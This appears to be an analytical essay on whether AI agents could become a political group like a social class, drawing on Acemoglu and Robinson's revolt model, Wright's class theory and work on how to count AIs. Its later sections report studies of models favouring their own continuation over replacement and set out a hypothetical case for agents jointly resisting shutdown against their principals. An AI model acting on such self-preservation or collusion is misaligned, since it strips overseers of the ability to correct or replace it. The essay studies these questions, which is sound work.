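# Do AI agents form a political group, as social classes do?

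## What political economists mean by a rising group

Political economy is the study of how economic interests and political power affect each other. Many political economists explain changes in laws and constitutions with the rising-group model, in which people who share an interest gain wealth or numbers, learn to act together, and then have the rules rewritten in their favour. English merchants and landowners won such changes from their kings in the seventeenth century, and European workers won them more slowly from the propertied classes in the nineteenth and twentieth. The group is often a social class, though it need not be. A social class is made up of people who share a class position, meaning a place in the economy such as owner or wage worker.

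AI agents are computer systems equipped to pursue a task over many steps, for instance by browsing the web, writing programs or spending money. If they come to do much of the work that people now do, they might become a group of the same sort, with their own interests and the means to press them. This is a question about political role, which we can consider without first settling whether AI systems are conscious. Companies lobby, own land and win changes in the law, though people don't think companies have feelings.

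### Power by law and power in fact

In *Our Argument*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) begin by observing that nearly every policy has winners and losers. They define political power as a group's capacity to get the policies it wants despite resistance from other groups, and they argue that this power has two sources.

De jure power is power that laws and constitutions assign, such as votes or offices. Britain's Labour Party, for example, gains the de jure power to govern when voters elect it. De facto power comes from a group's resources and its ability to act together, whatever the law says. If two people want the same fruit and there is no law, the stronger one eats it, though brute force is only the crudest form of de facto power. Hugo Chávez had a great deal of de jure power in Venezuela after he won the presidency in 1998 and controlled the rewriting of the constitution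 a year later. The managers of the state oil company had no part in the presidency or the rewriting, but they had enough de facto power to lead a strike that crippled the economy for two months from December 2002.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, joined the two kinds of power into a cycle. It starts with a society's political institutions (who may vote, what a king may do without a parliament) and the distribution of wealth among its groups. The institutions determine who has de jure power, while wealth and the ability to act jointly determine who has de facto power. Both kinds of power shape the economic rules of the day, such as whose property the courts protect, and those rules determine who will be rich in the next period. Both kinds of power also shape the next period's political institutions, and the cycle repeats.

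The cycle mostly reproduces itself, since people in power tend to keep the institutions that put them there and rich people can pay for rules that keep them rich. Breaking it takes a shock, such as a new technology or trade route that enriches a different group. Until the sixteenth century, no group in England could muster enough force to challenge the king, except in quarrels over the succession. The shock came when changes in the land market and the growth of Atlantic trade made landowners and merchants rich. They wanted their property safe, while kings wanted revenue, which medieval kings had often raised through arbitrary taxes and by defaulting on their debts. By the seventeenth century, landowners and merchants could pay for armies strong enough to defeat the king, and they did so in the Civil War that began in 1642 and again in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Afterwards they stripped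 the crown of much of its power over policy.

Two details matter when applying this account elsewhere. The merchants and gentry were a mixed group, and Acemoglu and colleagues claim only that important elements among them saw their interests as opposed to the king's, so a rising group evidently need not be uniform. Acemoglu and colleagues also work out only one of the two sources of de facto power, wealth. They leave the other, joint action, largely open because, they concede, economists had no satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together.

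### The arithmetic of a revolt

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the 2006 book that contains *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson use a game between the rich, who rule, and the poor, who are more numerous, to explain how people without a vote can get anything out of their rulers. The rich receive a share θ of total income, and a revolt would destroy a share μ. If the poor revolt, they win, the rich lose everything, and the poor divide what is left. The poor as a whole therefore have a share 1 − θ before a revolt and 1 − μ after it, so they gain by revolting exactly when θ is greater than μ.

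In a simple example, total income is 100, the rich receive 60, and a revolt would destroy 40. The poor now have 40, but after a revolt they would have the 60 that survived and the rich would have nothing. The threat of revolt is therefore real, and the rich have good reason to prevent one by making the poor as well off as a revolt would, which means moving 20 to them. They can do this through a tax. If the rich are a tenth of the population, a 40% tax on all incomes, with the proceeds shared out equally, collects 24 from the rich and gives them back 4. The poor end up with 60, the rich with 40, and nobody revolts. Taxation also wastes some income, so the rich lose a little more than 20.

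The poor in this example gain 20 through de facto power, without having a vote or actually revolting. If a revolt would have destroyed 70 of the 100, however, the poor would have been left with 30 instead of 40, so their threat would have been empty and the rich could have kept the tax at zero. Rulers have to concede more when society is more unequal and when a revolt would destroy less.

Acemoglu and Robinson know that this is crude, since real revolutions seldom share the spoils evenly. They use the threat of revolution as a limit on what rulers can do, and do not try to explain how revolutions unfold.

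### Why the rich give away votes as well as money

In the example so far, the rich have paid the poor and the constitution has not changed. The order of events shows why a group would want new rules. The rich paid first, and the poor then decided whether to revolt. If the poor instead had to decide first, relying on a promise, the rich would set the tax afterwards. Once the poor had decided not to revolt, the rich would do best by setting the tax at zero. The poor can foresee this, so they revolt, even though a transfer of 20 would have left them just as well off and the rich far better off. Both sides can see this bargain, but they cannot make it, because the rich would have the power to break their promise. In ordinary business a court would enforce the contract, but here the rich control the courts.

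The trouble is greater because the poor can't threaten a revolt all the time. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that a mass threat needs many unlikely things at once: people must organise, the organisation must become strong enough to matter, and the rulers must be unable to use the army. Harvest failures, depressions and lost wars bring such moments, but they pass, so when the poor are strong, they will probably soon be weak again.

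The Peasants' Revolt of 1381 is the book's clearest case. After a new poll tax, peasants from Essex and Kent marched on London, and on 14 June King Richard II met the Essex men and agreed to abolish serfdom and let them rent land at fourpence an acre. Many went home. The next day he agreed to the Kentish men's demands as well, and they dispersed after the mayor's party killed their leader, Wat Tyler. Once London was safe, the king revoked his pardons and had the surviving leaders executed. He claimed that promises made under threat did not bind him in law.

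People presumably believed him because promises of this sort sometimes hold. In a third version of the game, a promise holds only with some probability p. If p is one half, a promised transfer of 20 is worth 10 to the poor, and the rich would have to promise 40 to make it worth 20. But taxes waste income, and beyond some rate even the poor no longer want them higher. Suppose taxes can move at most 30. A promise of 30 is then worth 15, which gives the poor an expected 55. They would get 60 by revolting, so no promise can prevent a revolt. In general, a promise averts revolt only if p times the largest possible transfer is at least θ − μ. Here, the poor would need to believe that the promise has at least a two in three chance of holding.

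If the rich give the poor the vote, the poor, who are the majority, can set the tax themselves and take the 30 without having to trust anyone. They end up with 70, which is more than they would have after a revolt. The rich keep something under 30, which is better than nothing. This is the core of the theory, which Acemoglu and Robinson had already put forward in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Transfers today do not guarantee transfers tomorrow, but a wider vote changes who will decide tomorrow. A group with temporary de facto power therefore uses it to obtain lasting de jure power. J. R. Stephens, a speaker for the Chartists, the British movement for universal male suffrage, called the vote "a knife and fork question" in 1839. The theory explains why he asked for the vote rather than directly for food.

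New rules tend to last longer than promises because people build on them. Parties and trade unions grow up around elections and would lose if elections were abolished, and an elected majority may gain some control over the army. This protection is only partial, since coups happen, and it works only if the new rules actually move power. In 1905 Tsar Nicholas II answered an uprising by creating a parliament, the Duma, but kept the right to dissolve it. He dissolved the first Duma in July 1906 and the second in June 1907, and let his prime minister narrow the electorate.

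The rich can also use force. If repression destroys a fraction of everyone's income but keeps the rich in charge, they compare what would remain of their 60 with the just under 30 they would have under democracy. With these numbers, they would choose repression unless it cost them about half their income or more. Inequality therefore makes revolt more tempting to the poor and democracy more frightening to the rich. In this theory, democracy has its best chance at middling levels of inequality. Apartheid South Africa is an example of very high inequality, and its rulers chose repression for decades.

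Acemoglu and Robinson collect many cases in which rulers widened the vote amid unrest, and some of those rulers said why they were doing it. Earl Grey told the British parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Such cases show that rulers were afraid, but they are weaker evidence that fear was decisive, since the same decades also brought industry, new ideas and much else. Acemoglu and Robinson say that their mechanism fits votes for men better than votes for women, which came later, as women entered the workforce and views of their role changed. Women's suffrage was a large change of rules in favour of a group that did not have to threaten a revolution to get it.

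The theory also implies that the demand for rights and offices comes from groups that are strong now but fear they won't stay strong. A group that was sure to stay strong would have little use for new rules, because it could keep taking what it wanted.

### What the game takes for granted about a group

The mathematics doesn't require the two sides to be rich and poor. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for ethnic groups, religious groups and armies, and mention Mauritius, where people of East Indian descent faced a coalition that included both wealthy white planters and poor descendants of African slaves. So a group need not be a class to be one of the two sides, but it must meet four conditions, which Acemoglu and Robinson mostly assume.

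Membership is fixed in advance. Some fraction of the population is rich and the rest is poor, and nobody changes groups or belongs to both during the game. The book later adds a middle class, whose membership is also fixed.

The members have the same interests, because every poor person in the game has the same income and therefore wants the same tax. Acemoglu and Robinson state this explicitly, and it is part of their justification for treating millions of people as one player. It also lets them avoid the question of class consciousness, which is the members' awareness that they share a position and interests, and their readiness to act on it.

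The theory includes a fairly long discussion of free riding, which is letting others bear the burden of a shared effort while enjoying its result, but then assumes that the group's members have already overcome it. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, considers this the central mistake because it revives an old habit in social science of deducing what a group will do from what would be good for it. He has a point. The fact that a revolt would benefit the poor as a whole doesn't by itself lead any of them to join it. One possible reply is that the theory already uses the difficulty of organising to explain why threats of revolt are rare and short. That explains why the poor are usually weak, but it doesn't predict when they will be strong, so it doesn't help us judge whether a new kind of group will act.

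Finally, the group has resources of its own. The poor have their 40 before any revolt, and they have their numbers. The English merchants had ships and money. Rulers can tax these resources or send soldiers against their owners, but they lose something either way, and in the game the poor are still there after the repression. No one in this literature considers a case in which the rich could switch the poor off.

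### AI agents in the place of the group

Applying these conditions to AI agents requires a few terms. In AI, a *model* is a trained system defined by its numerical parameters, called weights. This sense of the word is unrelated to the rising-group model or to economists' game-theoretic models. Developers release models in lines, and each release is a *version* with its own weights. An *instance* is one running session of a model, with its own instructions and memory, and *copies* are instances that run on the same weights. An *agent* is an instance that someone has given tools and a task to pursue over many steps, and its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, if an airline uses one model to rebook stranded passengers and has five thousand sessions running, those sessions are five thousand agents, all copies of one another, with a single principal. If a rival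 airline uses the same version for the same job, its agents are also copies of the first airline's agents, but they have a different principal.

The argument that AI agents are a rising group compares them to the English merchants. Trade made the merchants rich under rules that other people had written, and they eventually got the rules changed. Automation might similarly strengthen agents by giving them a growing share of the economy's work, and with it money, information and access to the systems everyone depends on. The argument requires six premises about AI agents and one about groups in general. Anyone who rejects one of the seven can reject the argument, though the rules might still change in some other way, as they did for women.

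1. *Membership.* AI agents make up a group, and there is a reasonably settled answer to who belongs to it. They are, after all, a different kind of thing from the people they work for.
2. *Shared interests.* The members want some of the same things from laws and institutions, and many humans want the opposite. Rules on when people may shut agents down, or on whether agents may own property, are the obvious candidates.
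3. *Loyalty.* When these interests clash with the wishes of their principals, the members side with one another.
4. *Joint action.* The members can act together, and free riding does not stop them. Copies seem well placed here, since they run on the same weights and might be expected to reach the same decision.
5. *Independent power.* The members have de facto power of their own, which their principals cannot withdraw at will. It might come from the money they handle or from the damage that a stoppage would do.
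6. *Line of conflict.* The main political division runs between AI agents on one side and humans on the other, and does not cut across both.
7. *The rising-group model.* A group that meets these conditions uses its de facto power to have the rules rewritten in its favour.

AI agents will therefore press for rules that favour them, and humans will have to give way or bear the burden of suppressing them.

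## Who would count as a member

The argument needs AI agents to form a group with a reasonably settled membership. AI agents are seldom hard to tell from people, but it is harder to say what counts as one agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents call because the householder's devices have been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen because the law needs someone to hold liable. For a theory of rising groups, the answer determines how large the group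 is and how long a member lasts.

### What one AI might be

Philosophers have mostly approached the problem by asking what a person is talking to in a chat. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers says it is a virtual entity that belongs to the memory of a particular conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, this means we can make sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it has a mind.

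*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out tests for identifying the thing we talk to when we talk to an AI. That thing must really process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires must be consistent with each other and match those that theorists ascribe to it. The weights do badly on these tests. A set of weights is an abstract object, rather like a formula, and it doesn't change during a conversation. The same weights also produce very different behaviour in different settings. The computer does no better, since a provider may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while each machine handles many other conversations.

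This leaves the instance, regardless of where its hardware is. But a provider can also switch a conversation to another model partway through, for example to a slower one that reasons at greater length. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a chain of instances in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with Amazon's shopping cart, which is a single cart for the customer even though computers around the world keep it up to date.

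Beckmann and Butlin think that the instance ends when the model changes. To produce each new word, a model uses internal results from all the earlier ones, and by their count Meta's Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such links after reading a hundred words or word fragments. A different model can read the transcript, but it can't take over the links. Beckmann and Butlin are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the steps of the computation are so weakly connected that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. If he is right, nothing in a chat lasts long enough to be a member of anything. The links show that more than a transcript passes from step to step, but counting them can't answer the philosophical question of how much connection a lasting individual needs. Counting threads and counting instances give different numbers of members only when a provider switches models, so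 this report calls both "instances" from here on.

In the essay *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critic complains that this approach deals mostly with mechanics and neglects what talking to these systems is like. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from that experience. People who often use Claude, Anthropic's line of models, may read an unfamiliar text and judge it "so Claude" without knowing which version or instance produced it. They are recognising a persona, the character a model presents. Loi compares it to a guitarist's style, which listeners can recognise in a solo they have never heard and which another guitarist can imitate. He grants that nobody has yet tested whether people would still recognise the persona without the brand name and familiar catchphrases. His argument about identity doesn't depend on such a test. It requires only that a character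 can be separate from whatever bears it. A different model could present the same character, and a single conversation could continue after the character has changed.

Jan Kulveit adds two larger candidates in *The Pando Problem* (2025). One is the lineage. If a developer keeps updating a model while its name, character and use stay much the same, we might treat the whole series as one individual. The other is all AI systems together. Developers train their models in similar ways on overlapping data, so the models may act as a loose "superorganism", much as European colonisers transformed continents without a common plan. Kulveit's title refers to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks on a single root system. Someone could count 47,000 trees, since felling one trunk leaves the others standing, but a geneticist could reasonably count one. Kulveit thinks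 AI systems can also be counted in several defensible ways, with no single correct answer.

Other recent work also tends to support more than one answer. Beckmann and Butlin cite Jones and colleagues (2026), who argue that the right level for counting AI systems varies with the context. Loi cites experiments by Douglas and colleagues (2026), including Kulveit, on whether models can think of themselves in different ways, such as the weights, the character or the lineage, and whether this changes their behaviour. If it does, developers could partly determine who belongs to the group by training their models to treat a particular one of these as "I".

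In *The Age of Em* (2016), published before today's chatbots existed, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of "ems", human brains that have been scanned and run as software. Employers want the most productive workers, so most ems are copies of a small number of people, perhaps a thousand or fewer. All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects clans to become the main unit of trust and much of social life, rather as extended families are in some human societies. An em can also split off a short-lived copy, called a "spur", which works for a few hours and then ends or retires. The clan has a reputation to protect and continues to exist even though its individual members may not last long.

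A set of AI instances running on the same weights looks like a clan of ems (emulated human minds). But unlike an AI instance, each em is a copy of an adult who already had a name, a childhood and a settled view of who counted as family, so it has a reason to care about its clan from the start. Whether copies of an AI model want the same things, and whether they would cooperate, are separate questions.

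### Two copies on opposite sides, and three other cases

Suppose two rival airlines each have an agent bargain for the same landing slot, and both agents run on the same weights. If an AI is an instance, these are two members on opposite sides, like two lawyers who trained at the same firm. If it is the weights, the lineage or AI as a whole, one member is bargaining with itself. The same is true if it is the persona, unless each airline has given its agent its own character. Kulveit compares this to holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. Staging a fight is easy, but a real contest is nearly impossible because each hand knows too much about the other. The comparison helps only if copies have a similar connection, and the airlines' agents lack that knowledge because they do not see each other's instructions. Arbel and colleagues point out that a cluster of agents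 may share the same goals, have competing ones, or both.

Suppose a developer retires version 3 of a model and moves its customers to version 4. On the weights view, one member has gone and another has arrived, although the developer can keep the old file and run it again. On the lineage view, the member has only been updated, and AI as a whole has lost nothing. For instances, retirement means only that no new ones will start on version 3. The persona survives if version 4 seems like the same character, and people may disagree about whether it does. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users protested at losing a model they found warmer or more familiar. OpenAI restored access, then announced the retirement again in January 2026. Loi cites Lai (2026), who found a good deal of personal attachment as well as practical dependence in 1,482 public posts about the protest. Loi does not think this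 proves that people track a persona, and he is right to be cautious, since the posts came from people who cared enough to write. Still, the case suggests that the persona was what mattered to some users.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a competitor downloads and retrains them to sell its own service. This case makes the weights a poor candidate for membership. Strictly, any change to the weights makes a new model, so even a minor correction would end one member and create another. If we allow small changes, we need to say how much change is too much. The lineage now has two branches, which belong to competing companies. The persona may disappear, or the competitor may keep it on purpose. Kulveit thinks that a developer with enough data could also recreate a character on a different model, so a competitor might take the persona without the weights. The new sessions are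 new instances, as they would have been without the retraining. If AI as a whole is the single member, retraining doesn't change the membership.

The last case is an instance that ends when its task is done, such as rebooking a passenger. A member disappears only on the instance view, where such losses would be routine. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes minds that start out mature and that an owner can delete and immediately replace with a copy of the newest edition. Economic pressure would favour frequent replacement, which could produce vast numbers of very short lives.

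The short lives of AI instances fit badly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which groups want lasting rules because they fear being weak later. An instance that ends tonight could want a new constitution only for the sake of something that outlives it, such as its copies, its successors or the state of the world. A persona or a lineage lasts long enough to benefit from new rules, but if these are the members, the group is very small.

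### How many members there are

The number of members depends on what counts as one. Suppose the first airline has 5,000 sessions running and its rival 3,000, all on version 4 of one model. A bank has 2,000 sessions on version 3 of the same model, and a hotel chain has 1,000 on a different developer's model. Each developer gives all its versions the same character. There are then 11,000 members if each session counts as one, three if each model version does, and two if each developer's character does.

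| What counts as one AI | Members now | If the bank moves to version 4 | If every customer doubles its sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 11,000 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| Weights | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Persona | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lineage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All AI systems | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even the number of instances can mean either how many run at once or how many run in a day. If each session lasts 15 minutes, an airline that keeps 5,000 instances running around the clock starts 480,000 a day. Someone who wants the group to look large can use the daily total, although no more than 5,000 instances ever exist at once.

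An argument that AI agents are a class has to choose one candidate from the table and keep to it. Eleven thousand members who last for decades and all think alike would be a formidable group, but no single row describes one. That description combines the size in the first row with the long life of the lineage.

Arbel and colleagues cite two figures to indicate the scale of real deployments. Kimi K2.5's developer claims the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that there would be billions of agents. The first is a claim about capacity and the second is a forecast, so neither shows how many agents are running.

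The number of members depends largely on who pays. Shulman and Bostrom observe that software needs only hardware to multiply, and that companies can keep building hardware as long as its earnings cover the cost. A population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. The minds themselves need not decide to grow in number. If the airline buys twice as much computing, there are twice as many instances. If it cancels the contract, there are none, whereas English kings could not have reduced the number of merchants in this way.

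The number of AI agents would matter most if they could vote, since the vote helps a group like the poor only if it is the majority. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds whose interests matter morally would be the great majority of the population, so ordinary democratic principles would give them control over transfer payments and property law. They imagine that people could duplicate themselves, to show that the problem comes from copying rather than from machines. We would then expect the constitution to change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They mention that a person who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them, so that someone who made 99 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy.

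Buying votes by creating more voters has a human precedent. In Scottish counties before 1832, landowners split the legal title to their estates among friends and dependants, each of whom could then vote. Applying the sharing rule to AI agents would first require establishing which voters are copies. The airlines' 8,000 agents plainly are, but a company could retrain the weights slightly for each customer and claim a new voter every time. Lawmakers could give all models descended from the same original a single vote, but this would also group together models that competitors had trained in quite different directions. They could instead give less weight to voters who resemble one another, but a company would then vary its agents' trivial traits and leave their politics unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

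Arbel and colleagues propose that the law define the unit as an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It could act only through a digital certificate, so nobody would need to know how many AI instances were involved. An AI that managed an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might spend the money on something else. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to be lasting units with coherent goals, which is close to what the rising-group model requires.

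If this worked, one could count the members in a register. In the English case, the merchants existed as a group before they won new rules, but here the rules would create the members. Each member would also have human owners, who might have political aims of their own.

### Whether human classes are any easier to count

Doubtful cases and the coming and going of instances don't show that AI agents are not a class, because social classes also have unclear boundaries and changing members. A plumber may be a worker until she hires an assistant, and a factory worker may own shares through his pension. People also move between classes, and they die. In 1927 the economist Joseph Schumpeter compared a class to a hotel or an omnibus, "always full, but always of different people". Acemoglu and Robinson leave out these complications by fixing membership in advance, and this doesn't ruin their theory.

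Scholars have disagreed about what a member of a human class is. In the 1980s British sociologists argued over whether to classify a married woman by her own job or by her husband's, which amounted to asking whether classes consist of people or of households. Both sides could still count the people in a household. Kulveit gives the example of Reinhold Messner reaching the summit of Everest, where nobody asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation got there, because in a human being these go together. The same person does the work, remembers it the next day and lives under whatever rules a strike has won. With AI agents, an instance does the work, a persona has the character and a lineage continues into the future, and someone can change one of these without changing the others.

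People are also much harder to add and remove than AI agents. Employers have often brought in workers from elsewhere to break a strike or hold down wages, but many of those workers settled, had children and joined unions themselves. When an airline closes 5,000 AI sessions at the end of the holiday season, they don't stay in the area as those workers did.

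## Whether AI agents have interests in common

Even if the number of AI agents were settled, the argument would apply to them only if they shared some interests in laws and institutions. "Interest" here can mean either what is good for a person because of their place in the economy or what that person wants.

In *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) distinguishes objective interests from subjective ones. He defines class interests as the material interests people have because of their place in the economy, such as their living standards, working conditions, leisure and security. People can have these interests without class consciousness. For example, a warehouse worker who would earn more with a stronger union has a class interest in one, even if she opposes unions. Her interest is objective because it follows from her job, whatever she believes,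 while her opposition is subjective.

People who do the same work can have common interests because they need food, rest and housing whatever their job, and the job affects how they can get them. An AI agent brings no such needs to its work. A lorry runs better with regular oil changes, but that doesn't give it an interest in cheap oil. An AI agent might have interests if it is conscious and can feel well or badly. Or it might have goals, in which case whatever helps it reach them is good for it in a weaker sense. That is enough for it to have political interests, as companies do without feelings.

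Agents that have goals may still be in different positions. Wright says managers have a contradictory class location, because they can fire workers and owners can fire them. An agent that starts sub-agents and closes them when they finish is in a similar position. If being closed is bad for an agent, this one benefits from its power to close others but is at risk of being closed itself.

### Who depends on whom

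Wright thinks that exploitation sets classes against each other, and he defines it by three conditions. First, the exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off. Second, this happens because the exploiters keep the exploited from some productive resource, such as land. Third, the exploiters take some of what the exploited produce. If only the first two hold, Wright calls the relation oppression without exploitation.

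Wright compares South Africa with North America. White settlers in both places took land from the people living there. In South Africa they then depended on those people to work the farms and later the mines. In North America they did not, and he argues that this is why they could answer resistance with genocide. Exploiters need the exploited to stay alive and keep working, and this gives the exploited some power.

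If humans come to depend on AI agents for much of their work, two of Wright's conditions for exploitation are easy to meet, since the agents own no computers and the owners keep what the agents' work earns. It is less clear whether the agents are worse off. The airline's profit leaves its rebooking agents no worse off unless they had some other use for the money or the computing time. Agents with no goals of their own are no more exploited than lorries are, but agents whose work crowds out their goals might be exploited even if they feel nothing.

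AI systems also depend on humans, because people build, power and repair their computers. An agent with almost any goal would therefore have reason to keep those people at work. If machines could look after the data centres, AI agents would still need the land and electricity but not the people, much as the settlers in North America needed the land but not the people living on it. Owners also depend on AI agents less than it seems, since they need the work but not any particular agent. An airline can shut down one agent and start a copy within seconds, which no mine owner could do with a miner.

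Wright adds that exploited people always keep some control over how hard they work, because they are "conscious agents, not robots". Their exploiters therefore have to pay for supervision or win their consent. If AI agents are robots in Wright's sense and can't hold back effort, they lack the main power he attributes to the exploited, however much humans need their work.

Marxists also ask whether an AI agent could be a worker at all. For Marx, a machine only passes its own cost on to what it makes. If a loom costs £1,000 and wears out after weaving cloth for 1,000 shirts, it adds £1 to each shirt. A worker adds more than he costs. The employer might pay him £5 a day, which is enough to live on, while his day's work adds £8 to the goods. The extra £3 is surplus value, which is the source of profit and what workers and owners fight over. If AI agents are machinery, they are part of what the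 owners own, but if they are workers, they belong on the workers' side of that conflict.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue in *Inhuman Power* (2019) that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could do the whole range of human work, could in principle produce surplus value as a human worker does. Marx thought that employers buy labour power, a general capacity to work that people can apply to weaving today and bookkeeping tomorrow. An AGI would have this capacity too, so the usual reason for treating machines differently would not apply.

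A worker in Marx's sense owns his labour power and must sell it to live. A company that owns an AGI doesn't buy its labour power, because it already owns the machine. The AGI's position is closer to that of a slave, and Wright treats slavery and wage labour as different class relations. The AGI would become a wage worker only if the law let it own itself and it had bills to pay, such as rent for its computers. So the law would have to change before AI agents could hold the class position that is supposed to explain why the law changes.

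Dyer-Witheford and colleagues do not expect AI to help human workers. Khreiche, in *Book Review*, notes that they discuss AGI against the background of a "human surplus species", and the blurb on AbeBooks calls AI "an ultimate weapon for capital". In that role, AI serves the owners of capital, regardless of which class AI itself belongs to.

### The objection from design

People design AI agents, which is a simple reason to doubt that the agents have any interests apart from ours. This objection has three premises.

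1. An AI agent has interests only through its goals.
2. People set those goals, developers through training and principals through instructions.
3. The goals that people set concern people's business and give the agent no stake in its own future.

It follows that an agent has no interests that could conflict with those of the people it works for. The first premise is reasonable if we leave consciousness aside, but the other two can be challenged.

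The second premise overstates how precisely developers can set goals. They train a model on a lot of text and then adjust its weights until its outputs score well, and nobody can fully determine from the weights what goals this has produced. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred from GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody at OpenAI, its developer, intended this. But imprecise training shows only that an agent's goals can differ from its designers' goals, and a group also needs its members' goals to differ from ours in the same direction. A model that overvalues Japanese lives and one that overvalues cats do not have an interest in common as a result.

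Developers can also train an interest in survival into a model. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers further trained models on answers that gave first-person reasons for keeping the model running, then tested them in 36 new scenarios. In each, one AI system talked to the model for up to eight turns and another scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one scenario, a university help-desk assistant facing an account migration argued for its own continuation strongly enough to score 8, though it did not refuse instructions or deceive anyone. Models trained on answers without those reasons showed less self-preservation. So a concern for survival can spread well beyond the training examples, but its strength depends partly on what developers put in them.

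The third premise fails if an agent's goals give it a stake in its own future, even if nobody intended this. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and Nick Bostrom at greater length in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that almost any goal makes survival and resources useful. Suppose an agent's only goal is to rebook all of an airline's stranded passengers by midnight. If someone switches it off at ten with 200 passengers to go, it fails. With more computers it would finish sooner. So the agent has reason to stay on and to acquire resources, although its designers gave it neither aim. These would be objective interests in Wright's sense, because they follow from the agent's situation even if the agent never recognizes them. Since agents with very different goals would share them, they might be the common interests that the argument requires.

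This answer is weaker for agents with narrow or short-lived goals. A chess program that considers only legal moves can't win if someone unplugs it, but it has no way to take that into account. The rebooking agent doesn't need to survive either if a copy can take over the passenger list at ten. Its goal requires only that something finishes the job, and developers can arrange that with good records and spare copies. Agents would then often have an interest in more resources, but in their own survival only when they were hard to replace.

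### Two agents and one computer

Even agents that all value survival and resources may have conflicting interests. Suppose agents A and B both need a computer that can run only one of them next week. If each has a self-regarding goal, such as "that I keep running", A can get what it wants only if B does not. Their goals are worded the same but conflict. Kant mocked this sort of harmony with a remark he attributed to Francis I of France, that he wanted the same thing as the emperor Charles V, which was Milan.

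Now suppose A and B share an impersonal goal, meaning one about the state of the world that is the same whoever holds it. Both want a malaria vaccine trial completed. With the computer, A would have a 60% chance of completing it and B an 80% chance. Both then want B to have the computer, and A loses nothing it cares about by stopping. They might disagree about which of them would do better, but they could settle that with evidence. If A wants the vaccine and B wants cheaper flights, however, they are rivals again, even though both goals are impersonal.

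An agent can share a goal with some agents and compete over it with others. If A and B run on the same weights and each wants those weights to stay in use, neither minds which of them gets the computer. They would still be rivals of an agent that wanted another developer's weights to stay in use.

Money, electricity and computers are useful for nearly every goal, so agents with different goals would compete for them, which weakens the answer from Omohundro and Bostrom. But rivals can agree about rules. English merchants competed for the same cargoes, and all wanted the king to leave their property alone. A and B might both favour a law that let agents rent computers, since both would benefit from a larger supply. A law against closing any running agent would divide them, because it would protect whichever one already had the computer and keep the other waiting. Self-regarding agents can therefore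 share a political interest, but only in rules that help all of them. A shared impersonal goal would unite agents more thoroughly, but it would also unite them with people. For example, two agents working on the malaria vaccine would want the same result as a malaria charity.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested current models for self-regarding preferences. It cast each model as either the system in use or its proposed replacement, and varied how much better the replacement was. As the system in use, models tended to favour themselves when the improvement was small, and some accepted replacement as it grew. As the replacement, most favoured themselves given any improvement at all. Two copies of one model in these roles would thus favour opposite decisions when the improvement was small.

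In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers had GPT, Claude and Gemini pair model names with positive or negative words. On the public websites, all three linked their own name with good words and their rivals' names with bad ones. They had the same kind of bias, but each favored itself over the others. GPT-4o showed no significant preference when tested through the interface for programmers, possibly because it lacked information there about which model it was.

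### What models choose

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether models have consistent preferences at all. They wrote 500 short outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, in both orders, and required the answer "A" or "B". From the choices they estimated each model's utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. The method assumes that utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

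P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead by 1 on average and each variance is one half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

One test of consistency is how often choices go in a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would be circular a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time. The utilities of larger models were also more alike, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlaps.

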